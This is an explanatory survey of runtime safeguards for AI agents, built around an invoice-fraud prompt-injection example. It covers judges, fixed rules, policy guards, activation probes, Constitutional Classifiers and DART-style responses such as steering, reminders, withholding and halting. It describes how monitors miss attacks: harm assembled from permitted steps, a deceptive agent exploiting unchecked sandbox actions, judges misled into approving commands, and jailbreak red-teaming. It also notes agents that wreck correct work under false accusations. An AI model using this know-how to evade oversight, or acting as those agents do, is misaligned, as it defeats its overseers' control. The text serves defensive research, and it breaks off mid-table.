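If operators fear that the agent itself has harmful aims, they can replace the judge with a trusted monitor. The procedure is the same, and even a weak model should be able to compare two account numbers. Auto-review is not meant for agents with harmful aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intent could submit a request that looks harmless, and they recommend additional checks, such as monitoring the agent's written reasoning. They also found that their judge could be misled into approving dangerous commands.

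Developers can improve a judge without changing the agent. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic gave the judge more information about the environment it was protecting. The judge's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### Fixed rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing fixed rules, which a persuasive email can't talk round. One for the invoice case might look like this:

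```
rule @inspect_payment
trigger Transfer
check !is_approved_account
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a transfer, the software pauses before the tool runs. It calls `is_approved_account`, an ordinary function that looks up the account number in the company's list and returns true or false. The exclamation mark reverses the result, so the rule applies only to accounts not on the list. For those accounts, the software asks a person to approve or cancel the payment. The company could instead make the rule stop the task, take a prepared action or ask the model to reconsider.

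Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote one rule for each category. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, which covered 58 programs, the agent had not written the faulty code that the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Of the 31 remaining misses, 22 involved side channels, where a program leaks secrets through clues such as timing. The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

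Rules worked even better for a robot agent doing household tasks. They stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, and the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The rule writers already had these dangers in mind, because they worked from descriptions of the risks in the test. Yang's results suggest that rules can miss far more in areas they were not written for. He tested 174 rules, each of which searches the text of a proposed action for a pattern. The rules missed 6.1% of the actions they should have blocked in a collection of cases that the rules' developers had used to find and fill gaps. They missed 52.9% in cases from areas they did not target, such as cloud services and databases, even though nobody was trying to evade them.

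Language models can write rules faster than people can, but the rules may be too narrow or too broad. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a tenth of the risky coding cases, the rules caught 87.3% of the risky code in the remaining cases. But some of them protected only the files named in the examples, and a rule for the robot banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

People also make mistakes, usually by choosing convenience. Anthropic found that almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run practically any command. Auto mode sets such rules aside so the judge still checks those commands.

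### Guards that apply written policies

Some systems combine the flexibility of a judge with the precision of rules. In *GuardAgent* (2024), a language model receives a safety policy, plans how to check the agent against it, then writes and runs a short program to perform the check. The system labelled more than 98% of cases correctly on a test of access control for healthcare agents, and more than 83% on a test of web agents.

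*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) prepares its rules in advance. GPT-4o extracts them from policy documents, rewrites vague conditions so that each is plainly true or false, and merges duplicates. The system groups the rules by action, so for a proposed transfer it retrieves only the rules about transfers. It then searches the agent's history for the facts it needs, marks each condition true or false, and checks each of those rules.

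Some of the extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, so each one has a weight learned from examples. ShieldAgent uses the weights to compare taking the action with not taking it. Each option scores e^S, where S is the total weight of the rules it satisfies, and dividing both scores by their sum turns them into probabilities. The action counts as safe if

P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the company can adjust.

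Suppose the only relevant rule is that transfers may go only to verified accounts, and it has a weight of 2. If the account is unverified, making the transfer breaks the rule and scores e^0 = 1, while not making it satisfies the rule and scores e^2, about 7.4. The probabilities are then 0.12 for making the transfer and 0.88 for not making it, and the difference of −0.76 marks the transfer as unsafe at any sensible threshold. If the account is verified, both options satisfy the rule, so the difference is 0 and a threshold slightly below 0 allows the transfer.

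This logic is exact, but language models still supply many of the facts it uses. If a model accepts the fraudster's email as verification, the logic will approve the transfer.

Chen and colleagues built a test of 3,110 samples from web agents in six environments, with attacks aimed at either the agent's memory or the pages it visited. The first two columns of figures below cover the attacks through web pages. The last two come from a separate test in which each guard gave a running agent feedback on its actions. They show the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with policy in the environments with the lowest rate (GitLab, a software development site) and the highest (a maps site).

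| Guard | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Compliant tasks, GitLab | Compliant tasks, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the whole policy | 75.8% | 6.6% | 26.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked about each rule in turn | 81.6% | 15.0% | 32.0% | 75.1% |
| GuardAgent | 84.8% | 10.7% | 36.1% | 74.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.7% | 4.0% | 50.7% | 80.5% |

Asking about each rule separately caught more violations than giving GPT-4o the whole policy, but it more than doubled the false alarms. ShieldAgent did better on both measures, though on a test that its own developers designed. Its accuracy also overstates its effect on a working agent, since almost half the tasks completed on GitLab still broke a policy. One likely reason is that the guards in that test only advised the agent, whereas the main strength of an outside layer is that it can block actions.

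### Harm assembled from permitted steps

The main objection to outside layers, raised by Luo and colleagues, is that harm can build up from steps that are each allowed. For example, an attacker might have an agent gather information in response to one request and use it to redirect a payment much later. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* reports that checks on individual actions fail against such attacks.

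Suppose the fraudster's email only asks the agent to update the supplier's bank details, which is routine office work. When the user later asks the agent to pay the invoice, the account matches the company's records, so the transfer passes the rule. Nadella's principle that a model must not control its own permissions would help here if the company let only a person edit the list of approved accounts, but a company has to anticipate a gap like this to close it.

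A more general reply is to let the monitor read the whole trajectory. A judge that saw both the earlier change and the email that prompted it would have reason to hold the payment. In the *BraveGuard* tests, training guard models on complete trajectories raised their average accuracy from 38.8% to 82.4%. The training data came from the same OpenClaw software as the test data, which probably helped. However, one of the trained guards also outperformed other guard models on ATBench, a separate test that records agents' work in a different format.

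A monitor can judge only the steps it receives. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions took place inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive agent could exploit this. Timing also matters, so *StepGuard* (2026) tests guards on single steps and inside running agents as well as on complete trajectories. A verdict on the complete trajectory would come after the money had gone, so to stop the transfer the monitor must judge an unfinished record just before the tool runs, when the only sign of fraud may be a changed account number.

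## The case for reading activations but acting outside the model

If a model judge has to read the whole record of a task before every action, it does almost as much reading as the main model, and the company pays for both. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A probe avoids most of that expense because it reads activations that the main model has already computed. A company can also combine the two, using a probe to pick out the small share of traffic that looks suspicious and sending only that share to a separate classifier or judge.

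This approach doesn't change the model's computation, so it can't garble the output as steering can. It also keeps the decision to block in a component that developers can, at least in principle, test and revise separately.

### Cheap detectors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained detectors on about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. A linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, while adding almost no computation. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the main model worked better, slightly outperforming a classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

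The probe's success depended on how it combined the scores of individual tokens. One version averaged activations over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest classifier, since a short harmful passage barely affects the average of a long prompt. A better version keeps a running average:

a_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · a_(t−1)

Here s_t is the score of token t, and a_t is the running average at that point. The prompt's overall score is the highest value a_t reaches. A single token scoring 0.9 raises the average from 0 to 0.45, and three in a row raise it to about 0.79, however much harmless text surrounds them.

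The researchers then placed the probe in front of their strongest classifier, a retrained version of the main model itself. The cost of such a two-stage system is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, the classifier costs 100% and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In the tests, this design cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. At some settings it was even slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two detectors make different mistakes, so the probe screens out harmless prompts that the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

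But if the probe gives a harmful prompt a low score, the stronger classifier never receives it, so an attacker only has to get past the probe. The attacks in this study came from people targeting other systems, so the results provide little evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested a similar design against determined attackers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The system is meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains it on examples generated from a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless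 queries by 0.38 percentage points. It could also miss harm that was apparent only from the prompt and response together.

The researchers first replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the response in batches of tokens as Claude generates them, each time considering the whole conversation. Attackers found it harder to get past this classifier, but it used 50% more compute than the earlier system.

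To reduce the computing cost, they built a cascade in which a model about a third of the classifier's size screened every exchange and passed about 10% to the full classifier. Many false alarms from the small model were acceptable because flagged exchanges got a closer check instead of being refused. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the computing cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

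Finally, they replaced the small screening model with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. They estimate that a probe reading all 46 layers of an open model, Gemma 3 27B, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

The probe uses the usual formula, except that h joins the activations from every layer into one long list. If z_t is the raw total w·h + b at token t, training uses its average over the last M tokens:

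z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The researchers set M, the number of tokens averaged, to 16. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd token doesn't set off an alarm. In live use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

Another problem is that each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful response may open with several harmless sentences. If training penalised the probe for giving those sentences low scores, it would learn to treat ordinary text as suspicious. The researchers therefore multiply the penalty at each token by a weight:

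u_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄_s/τ) over all scored tokens s)

The constant τ sets how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. In an exchange with only two scored tokens, averages of 3 and −3 would give weights of 99.8% and 0.2%. The harmless opening of a harmful response therefore gets almost no weight, and a high score in a harmless exchange brings a heavy penalty.

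In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. So a classifier score that strongly indicates a harmless exchange can outweigh a probe score that mildly indicates a harmful one.

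Anthropic paid red-teamers to test each version by trying to make it answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
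| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses over 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier alone and about 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. During a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the classifier.

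The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the earlier system in 2025. But the researchers' own version of that earlier system refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But at the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found only about two vulnerabilities in the same number of queries, and that difference is too small to establish that adding the probe made the system harder to break. The results do suggest that Anthropic could save most of the cost without making the system noticeably easier to break.

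### What probes and classifiers each catch

The researchers also compared the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers.

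To find out why, the researchers ranked the exchanges by each detector's score. The two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's. The probe had learned from labels produced by another Constitutional Classifier, so the difference probably comes from reading activations instead of text. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Differences in ranking also don't measure the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that both detectors let through.

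Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same model prompted to act as a judge. The probe they chose missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while the judge missed 8.7%. But when a conversation began innocently and turned malicious over several messages, the probe missed 26.3% and the judge 13.5%. The probe also missed more of the attacks that another model had disguised, 42.5% compared with 20.7%.

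Their cascade has two thresholds. It allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower one, treats it as an attack if the score is above the higher one, and sends it to a judge if the score is in between. With Flash as the judge, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

Long prompts were the hardest problem. An existing probe design, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks placed in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A new design averages scores over each group of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, which cut the miss rate to 3%. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. Agents are likely to run into this problem because every tool result makes the context longer.

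### Probes in current products

Google now runs misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Anthropic does the same for cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a classifier. The probe and classifier together determine whether to block it. If it is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Fable 5, lists further classifiers for biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of competing models.

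The low refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++ may not carry over to these broader safeguards. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions, which can contain many queries, and Anthropic had deliberately made the safeguards cautious. Still, some of the blocks were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the weaker model answered instead.

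Anthropic's changes to its classifiers show the advantage of deciding outside the model. After consulting experts, it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. Steering has no equivalent written policy to edit. Anthropic also trained an improved classifier after someone reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, so that it would block that method.

Even when the action is taken outside the model, the probe makes many of the decisions. In the trial of Constitutional Classifiers++, it cleared about 94.5% of traffic by itself and contributed more than half of the final score for the rest. In Google's cascade, it can also classify a request as harmful without using the judge. Developers can measure a probe's errors, but they can't read its weights as they would a written policy.

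Anthropic has also reused the model's earlier computation to get an explanation in words. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. Claude names the type of harm, gives a priority for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. However, it relies on the judgement of the model that took part in the conversation, so it is a weaker safeguard if that model has been deceived or has harmful aims.

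### Readable rules over activations

A different solution is to make the use of activations easier to inspect. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) break a model's behaviour into 23 concepts, such as making a threat, posing as a human or discussing taxation. For each concept, they ask the model to revise short example texts while thinking about the concept, and record its activations. They then train a small neural network on these activations to estimate which concepts are present at each token.

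Written rules then combine the concepts:

```
tax scam: threaten AND taxation
phishing: create content AND
          (click OR provide OR personal information)
```

A rule fires once its required combination of concepts has appeared in the conversation. The operator can see which rule fired and which words triggered it, and can write new rules from existing concepts without retraining anything. The example texts can be reused with other models, although each model needs its own concept detector. The operator can read the rules, but the detector they rely on is still a neural network.

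Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine types of misuse, including romance scams and racist content. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on the types of misuse. On harmless conversations about similar topics, GAVEL raised almost no false alarms, while the classifier flagged 7% on average. Monitoring slowed the model by less than 1%.

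These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the test conversations and the examples used to train the concept detector. On two outside collections of ordinary conversations, GAVEL's false alarm rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. The higher rate would be far too high for automatic blocking.

GAVEL did better than a text judge when the model's purpose was hidden. In one test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice. A GPT-4 judge detected 24% of these cases, and GAVEL detected 73%. But GAVEL's rule looked for signs of building trust alongside health topics, and honest medical advice may contain both.

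### From conversations to agents

Most of this evidence concerns people trying to misuse a chat model. The red-teamers who attacked Constitutional Classifiers++ wanted answers to questions about weapons. Kramár and colleagues checked only the text going into the model and did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a task.

Anthropic's newer cybersecurity safeguards come closer to agents' work. Their training data gives extra weight to long agentic tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on software with publicly known flaws, but obtained no complete working attack from the model alone. In these tests, however, the user was still the attacker.

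To catch indirect prompt injection, Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products, flagging text that resembles an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Claude Code's auto mode combines these probes with its check on tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to get past both the probes on incoming data and the check on outgoing actions. Gray Swan's benchmark found low attack success rates, but it tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, so those rates don't measure this combination. Luo and colleagues' probe did not reliably flag injections.

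The invoice fraud would be hard for such a probe to detect, because the email looks ordinary. If the company used the probe's score to decide which payments the judge reviews, a low score would let the £4,200 through unchecked. It would be safer for the judge to review every payment to an unapproved account, whatever the probe's score. The probe could then screen the many searches and file edits that would be too expensive to review one by one, though a threshold that suits single conversations may raise too many alarms over hundreds of steps.

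## What works after a warning: steering, reminding, withholding or stopping

If a detector raises an alarm when the agent reads the fraudster's email, the software could steer the model, add a written reminder to its context, withhold the email or stop the task before the agent acts on the email. Researchers disagree about which works best. Luo and colleagues found that steering beat a reminder by a wide margin. Three months later, in September 2026, *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* introduced a defence called DART. Its developers tested both methods and chose the reminder.

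### How DART detects an attack

DART measures how far the agent's activations have moved in a harmful direction since the task began. Each time the agent receives a new item, such as a user message or a tool result, DART reads the activation at the last token, at one fixed layer. The score after item t is

A_t = (h_{t+1} − h_0) · u

h_0 is the activation after the developer's opening instructions, h_{t+1} is the activation after item t, and u is a direction of length 1. The total movement is the sum of the movements caused by each item, so A_t is the sum of the items' separate scores. Several small movements can therefore set off an alarm together, and the software can identify the item that contributed most.

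The obvious way to choose u, subtracting the average movement in harmless runs from the average in harmful ones, gives harmless items nonzero scores that add up over a long task. Suppose activations have two entries, and an item moves them by (2, 0) on average if it is harmless and by (1, 4) if it is harmful. Then u is (−1, 4), and a harmless item scores −2 along it while a harmful one scores 15. After ten harmless items the total is −20, and a harmful item raises it only to −5, which is still below the starting total of 0.

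DART fixes this by removing the part of the direction that lies along the average harmless movement. In the example, this leaves (0, 4), or (0, 1) once scaled to length 1. A harmless item now scores 0 and a harmful one 4, however long the task. Real items vary around their average, so DART also removes the directions in which harmless items vary most. These directions mainly reflect ordinary features of tool use, such as whether the text came from the user or a tool, and which tool. On the ASEval benchmark, the two corrections raised AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98 across six models.

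The detector responds mostly to the presence of an inserted instruction, whether or not the instruction is harmful. In one test, it flagged every malicious instruction but also 98% of harmless instructions presented in the same way. A genuine supplier's request to use a new bank account might therefore trigger a false alarm, which is a reason to choose a response that does little damage in such cases.

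### The reminder and its results

DART sets its alarm threshold so that about 10% of harmless test runs exceed it. When the score passes the threshold, DART adds a message that quotes the highest-scoring item. If that item is a document or tool result, the message tells the agent to treat it as untrusted data, not instructions. If the user's own requests are building towards harm, the message tells the agent to refuse. The agent then chooses its next action again, with all the earlier text still in its context.

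The developers tested DART on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the first benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable. DART flagged every attack, and average attack success fell from 84% to 25%. It also raised false alarms in 12% of harmless conversations, and the share of all harmless conversations that ended without a refusal fell from 93% to 85%. ToolShield, an earlier defence, puts fixed safety advice about each tool in the prompt from the start. It reduced attack success only to 55%, but 91% of harmless conversations ended without a refusal.

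DART detected all of these attacks, so when one still succeeded, the reminder had failed. The reminder stopped every attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B, but about half still succeeded on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

ASEval instead hides instructions in otherwise harmless tasks. DART caught 60% to 85% of these attacks, depending on the model, with no false alarms. Attack success fell from 97% to 52%, and performance on harmless tasks did not drop.

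Both benchmarks count an attack as successful if the agent's final response is not a refusal. That makes sense when the user is the attacker. But on ASEval, an attack would also count as successful if the agent ignored the hidden instruction and finished the user's task, so both the 97% and the 52% may be too high.

### A direct comparison with steering

In a separate experiment, DART's developers collected AgentDojo runs in which an agent had carried out an injected instruction. They went back to the point just before that action, applied a defence and let the model continue. Under their stricter measure, the defence succeeded only if the agent dropped the attacker's action and kept working on the user's task.

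For steering, they changed the activation z at one layer to

z' = z − α(z·u − μ)u

where μ is the average value of z·u in harmless cases. If that average is 2 and the current value is 10, steering with α = 1 brings the value back to 2, and α = 2 pushes it past the average to −6. They fitted the direction on other kinds of task, so it had not been tuned to the ones in the test.

On Qwen3-14B, the reminder succeeded in 52% of cases. Steering with α = 2 did better at its best layer, halfway through the model, where it succeeded in 68% of 37 cases. Its success rate was 43% over the three middle layers tested and 5% over the other three. The other two middle layers averaged about 31%, so a developer who picked either would probably have done better with the reminder. Gentler steering, with α at 1 or below, never succeeded in more than 16% of cases. Steering near the end of the model almost always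 failed, probably because the action was already determined by that point.

The reminder was hardly reliable either. It succeeded in 47% of cases on Qwen3-32B and only 20% on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

DART's developers give two main reasons for rejecting steering despite its higher peak performance. First, they had to find the layer and strength by hand and know of no procedure for setting them in advance, whereas they can set the alarm threshold using only harmless runs. Second, steering leaves nothing in the transcript to show that the defence acted or which text triggered it. A reminder does appear in the transcript, so a person can read it later and judge whether it was justified.

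The first reason is stronger, because a small error in the choice of layer could remove most of the benefit. The second is easier to address, because software that steers a model could log each intervention, along with the score and the suspect text. But a monitor that reads only the transcript would still miss the intervention.

### Why Agent MechSuits favoured steering

Steering also had the highest success rate in DART's comparison, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly in how far steering beat the reminder, and several features of Agent MechSuits favoured steering.

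The biggest difference is probably the outside judge. Luo and colleagues used it to pick the best of about eight steered actions, but allowed only one attempt with their reminder. DART used one fixed strength for each test. Picking the best of several actions may also explain why the choice of layer affected Luo and colleagues' results less. Even at the worst layer they report, attack success was 31% on Llama 3.1 8B and 35% on Qwen2.5 7B, lower than with the reminder.

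Only DART's reminders quoted the suspect text. Luo and colleagues also used smaller agents, with 7 to 9 billion parameters rather than the 14 to 32 billion in DART's comparison. A reminder works only if the model understands and acts on it, which smaller models do less well.

The attacks also differed. Luo and colleagues' reminder usually had to get the agent to disobey its user, whereas DART's only had to get the agent back to the user's harmless task.

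Finally, Luo and colleagues counted an action as safe if the agent showed any awareness of the danger or did nothing concretely harmful. A garbled command could therefore count as safe, and steering garbled far more of the output than the reminder did. DART's measure would have counted such a command as a failure, because the agent had stopped working on the user's task.

Neither study compared steering and reminders fairly. A fair comparison would let the judge choose from eight differently worded reminders as well as eight steering strengths, use the same attacks for both, and include the user's task in the score.

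### Prompting and steering in other tests

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared written instructions with up to six steering methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the researchers had also worked on Agent MechSuits, so the test was not run by opponents of steering.

Prompting was much better than steering at controlling the form of an answer, such as making the model write in lowercase, avoid commas or end with a set sentence. Prompting succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 28% to 39% for the best steering method for each model. No steering method produced the set sentence. Steering with a fixed direction may be able to shift the general character of a text, but it works poorly for specifying exact words.

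The results for tool use were closer. Agents had to call a tool, ask for missing information or recognise that no suitable tool existed. When the missing information or tool arrived, they had to make the right tool call. Prompting worked best on this follow-up step for all three models. In longer conversations with working tools, the best steering method did slightly better.

| Model | Follow-up success, prompting | Follow-up success, best steering | Long conversations, no intervention | Long conversations, prompting | Long conversations, best steering |
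|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.3% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Steering's lead in long conversations is weak evidence that it works better than a prompt. Each model had 600 conversations, and steering's lead on Gemma amounts to only one of them. The comparison also favours steering, because it sets the best of several steering methods, chosen after seeing the results, against a single prompt. The agents failed at least 89% of the time with every method.

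RealControlBench also includes a safety test, in which the model reads a proposed command and labels it safe or unsafe. The best steering method slightly beat prompting on Qwen and Gemma, while prompting did better on Llama. No method scored much above 51%, about what random guessing would achieve. Because the test only measures classification, even a good score would not have shown that the model would avoid unsafe commands when acting as an agent.

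In one small study, however, steering worked better than an instruction in the prompt. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. They steered Qwen2.5-3B only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another indicated that the model was about to ask anyway. In all three repetitions, this removed most of a simulated supervisor's work, while an instruction in the prompt increased it.

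Zavattari and colleagues also steered five models at the single token where each decided whether to ask a question. At the right layer, this turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions, while steering in random directions had almost no effect. The right layer varied between models, from 55% to 81% of the way through. These agents chose among three items in a toy workspace and faced no attacker, but the results suggest that steering can be precise when it targets one well-understood decision.

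Steering towards refusal in general is much less precise. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) steered Mistral, Gemma and Llama models along a single refusal direction. At the highest strength that still produced coherent text, the models made 82% to 90% fewer harmless tool calls. An agent that rarely uses its tools is safe mainly because it does little work. The paper therefore suggests conditional steering, which again requires a good detector.

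### Withholding content and halting the agent

DART's developers also tested two responses that don't depend on the model understanding a warning. Withholding replaces the suspect document or tool result with a note saying it was removed, and the agent continues without it. Halting forces the agent to refuse.

They compared these responses on flagged runs from AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task.

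| Model | No response | Reminder | Withholding | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% / 31% | 29% / 37% | 0% / 29% | 0% / 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% / 43% | 0% / 50% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% / 57% | 5% / 45% | 5% / 24% | 0% / 12% |
| Mistral 24B | 71% / 60% | 26% / 60% | 9% / 43% | 0% / 14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33% / 62% | 10% / 71% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% / 45% | 0% / 38% | 3% / 28% | 0% / 12% |
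| Average | 40% / 50% | 12% / 50% | 4% / 33% | 0% / 13% |

On average, the reminder prevented most of the attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. Withholding was safer but reduced that number by about a third, and halting reduced it by about three quarters. With 21 to 42 runs per model, small differences between cells could be due to chance.

The reminder can make smaller models much more vulnerable to attack, which the average does not show. It made attacks on Qwen3-8B slightly more successful, and the effect was much larger on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions. In InjecAgent's data-theft cases, the reminder raised attack success from 33% to 87% on Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% on Llama 3.1 8B. The reminder quotes the suspect text, and the DART paper suggests that small models read the quoted instruction as a new command. On MT-AgentRisk, a warning that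 quoted nothing worked better than the usual reminder for Qwen3-8B but worse for three larger models.

The developers therefore recommend reminders for models that handle them well and withholding for the rest. A company can find out which to use by testing both methods on its model with a set of known attacks before deployment.

Withholding would suit the invoice fraud case, because without the fraudster's email the agent would still have the invoice and would pay the account listed there. If the email were genuine and the supplier had changed banks, though, withholding it would send the money to the old account. Withholding is less useful when the user is the attacker, because removing one request leaves the user's other requests in place.

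Halting becomes more practical if false alarms are very rare. In a small test, DART's developers raised the threshold to the highest score seen in harmless runs. Halting then stopped every attack on MT-AgentRisk, and the agents still completed 80% to 100% of the harmless tasks. But on the messaging tasks, 50% of attacks on Qwen3-14B and 30% on Llama 3.1 8B still succeeded, presumably because many scored below the higher threshold.

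A milder option is to hold back only actions that the agent can't undo. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. It tested three responses on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to find independent evidence before deleting or reversing finished work. The second blocked every deletion or reversal until the agent cited independent evidence or the user confirmed the action. The third applied the same block only when the recent conversation showed signs that the agent was giving in.

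All three cut every measured failure rate by at least 40%. The rule helped agents reject false accusations, while the selective block prevented damage even after an agent had accepted one. In the invoice case, this suggests combining a written reminder, which might persuade the agent to distrust the email, with a hold on the transfer, which would still protect the company if the reminder failed.

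### When intervening does more harm than good

Any response to an alarm can also disrupt a task that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out when the benefits outweigh this harm. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of good runs that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

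p·r − (1 − p)·d

The first term is the gain from rescued tasks and the second is the loss from disrupted ones. Intervention helps if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

p > d/(r + d)

Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks. A reminder rescues half of the failures but disrupts 10% of the 900 good runs. It gains 50 tasks and loses 90, so the agent does better without it. The reminder helps only if the agent fails more than 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or 16.7%, of its tasks. If the reminder disrupted only 2% of good runs, it would lose 18 tasks instead of 90, and the threshold would fall to 3.8%.

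Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a small model trained to predict whether an agent would fail, which it did well (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. The table shows success rates without intervention and with the best of four versions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
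| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
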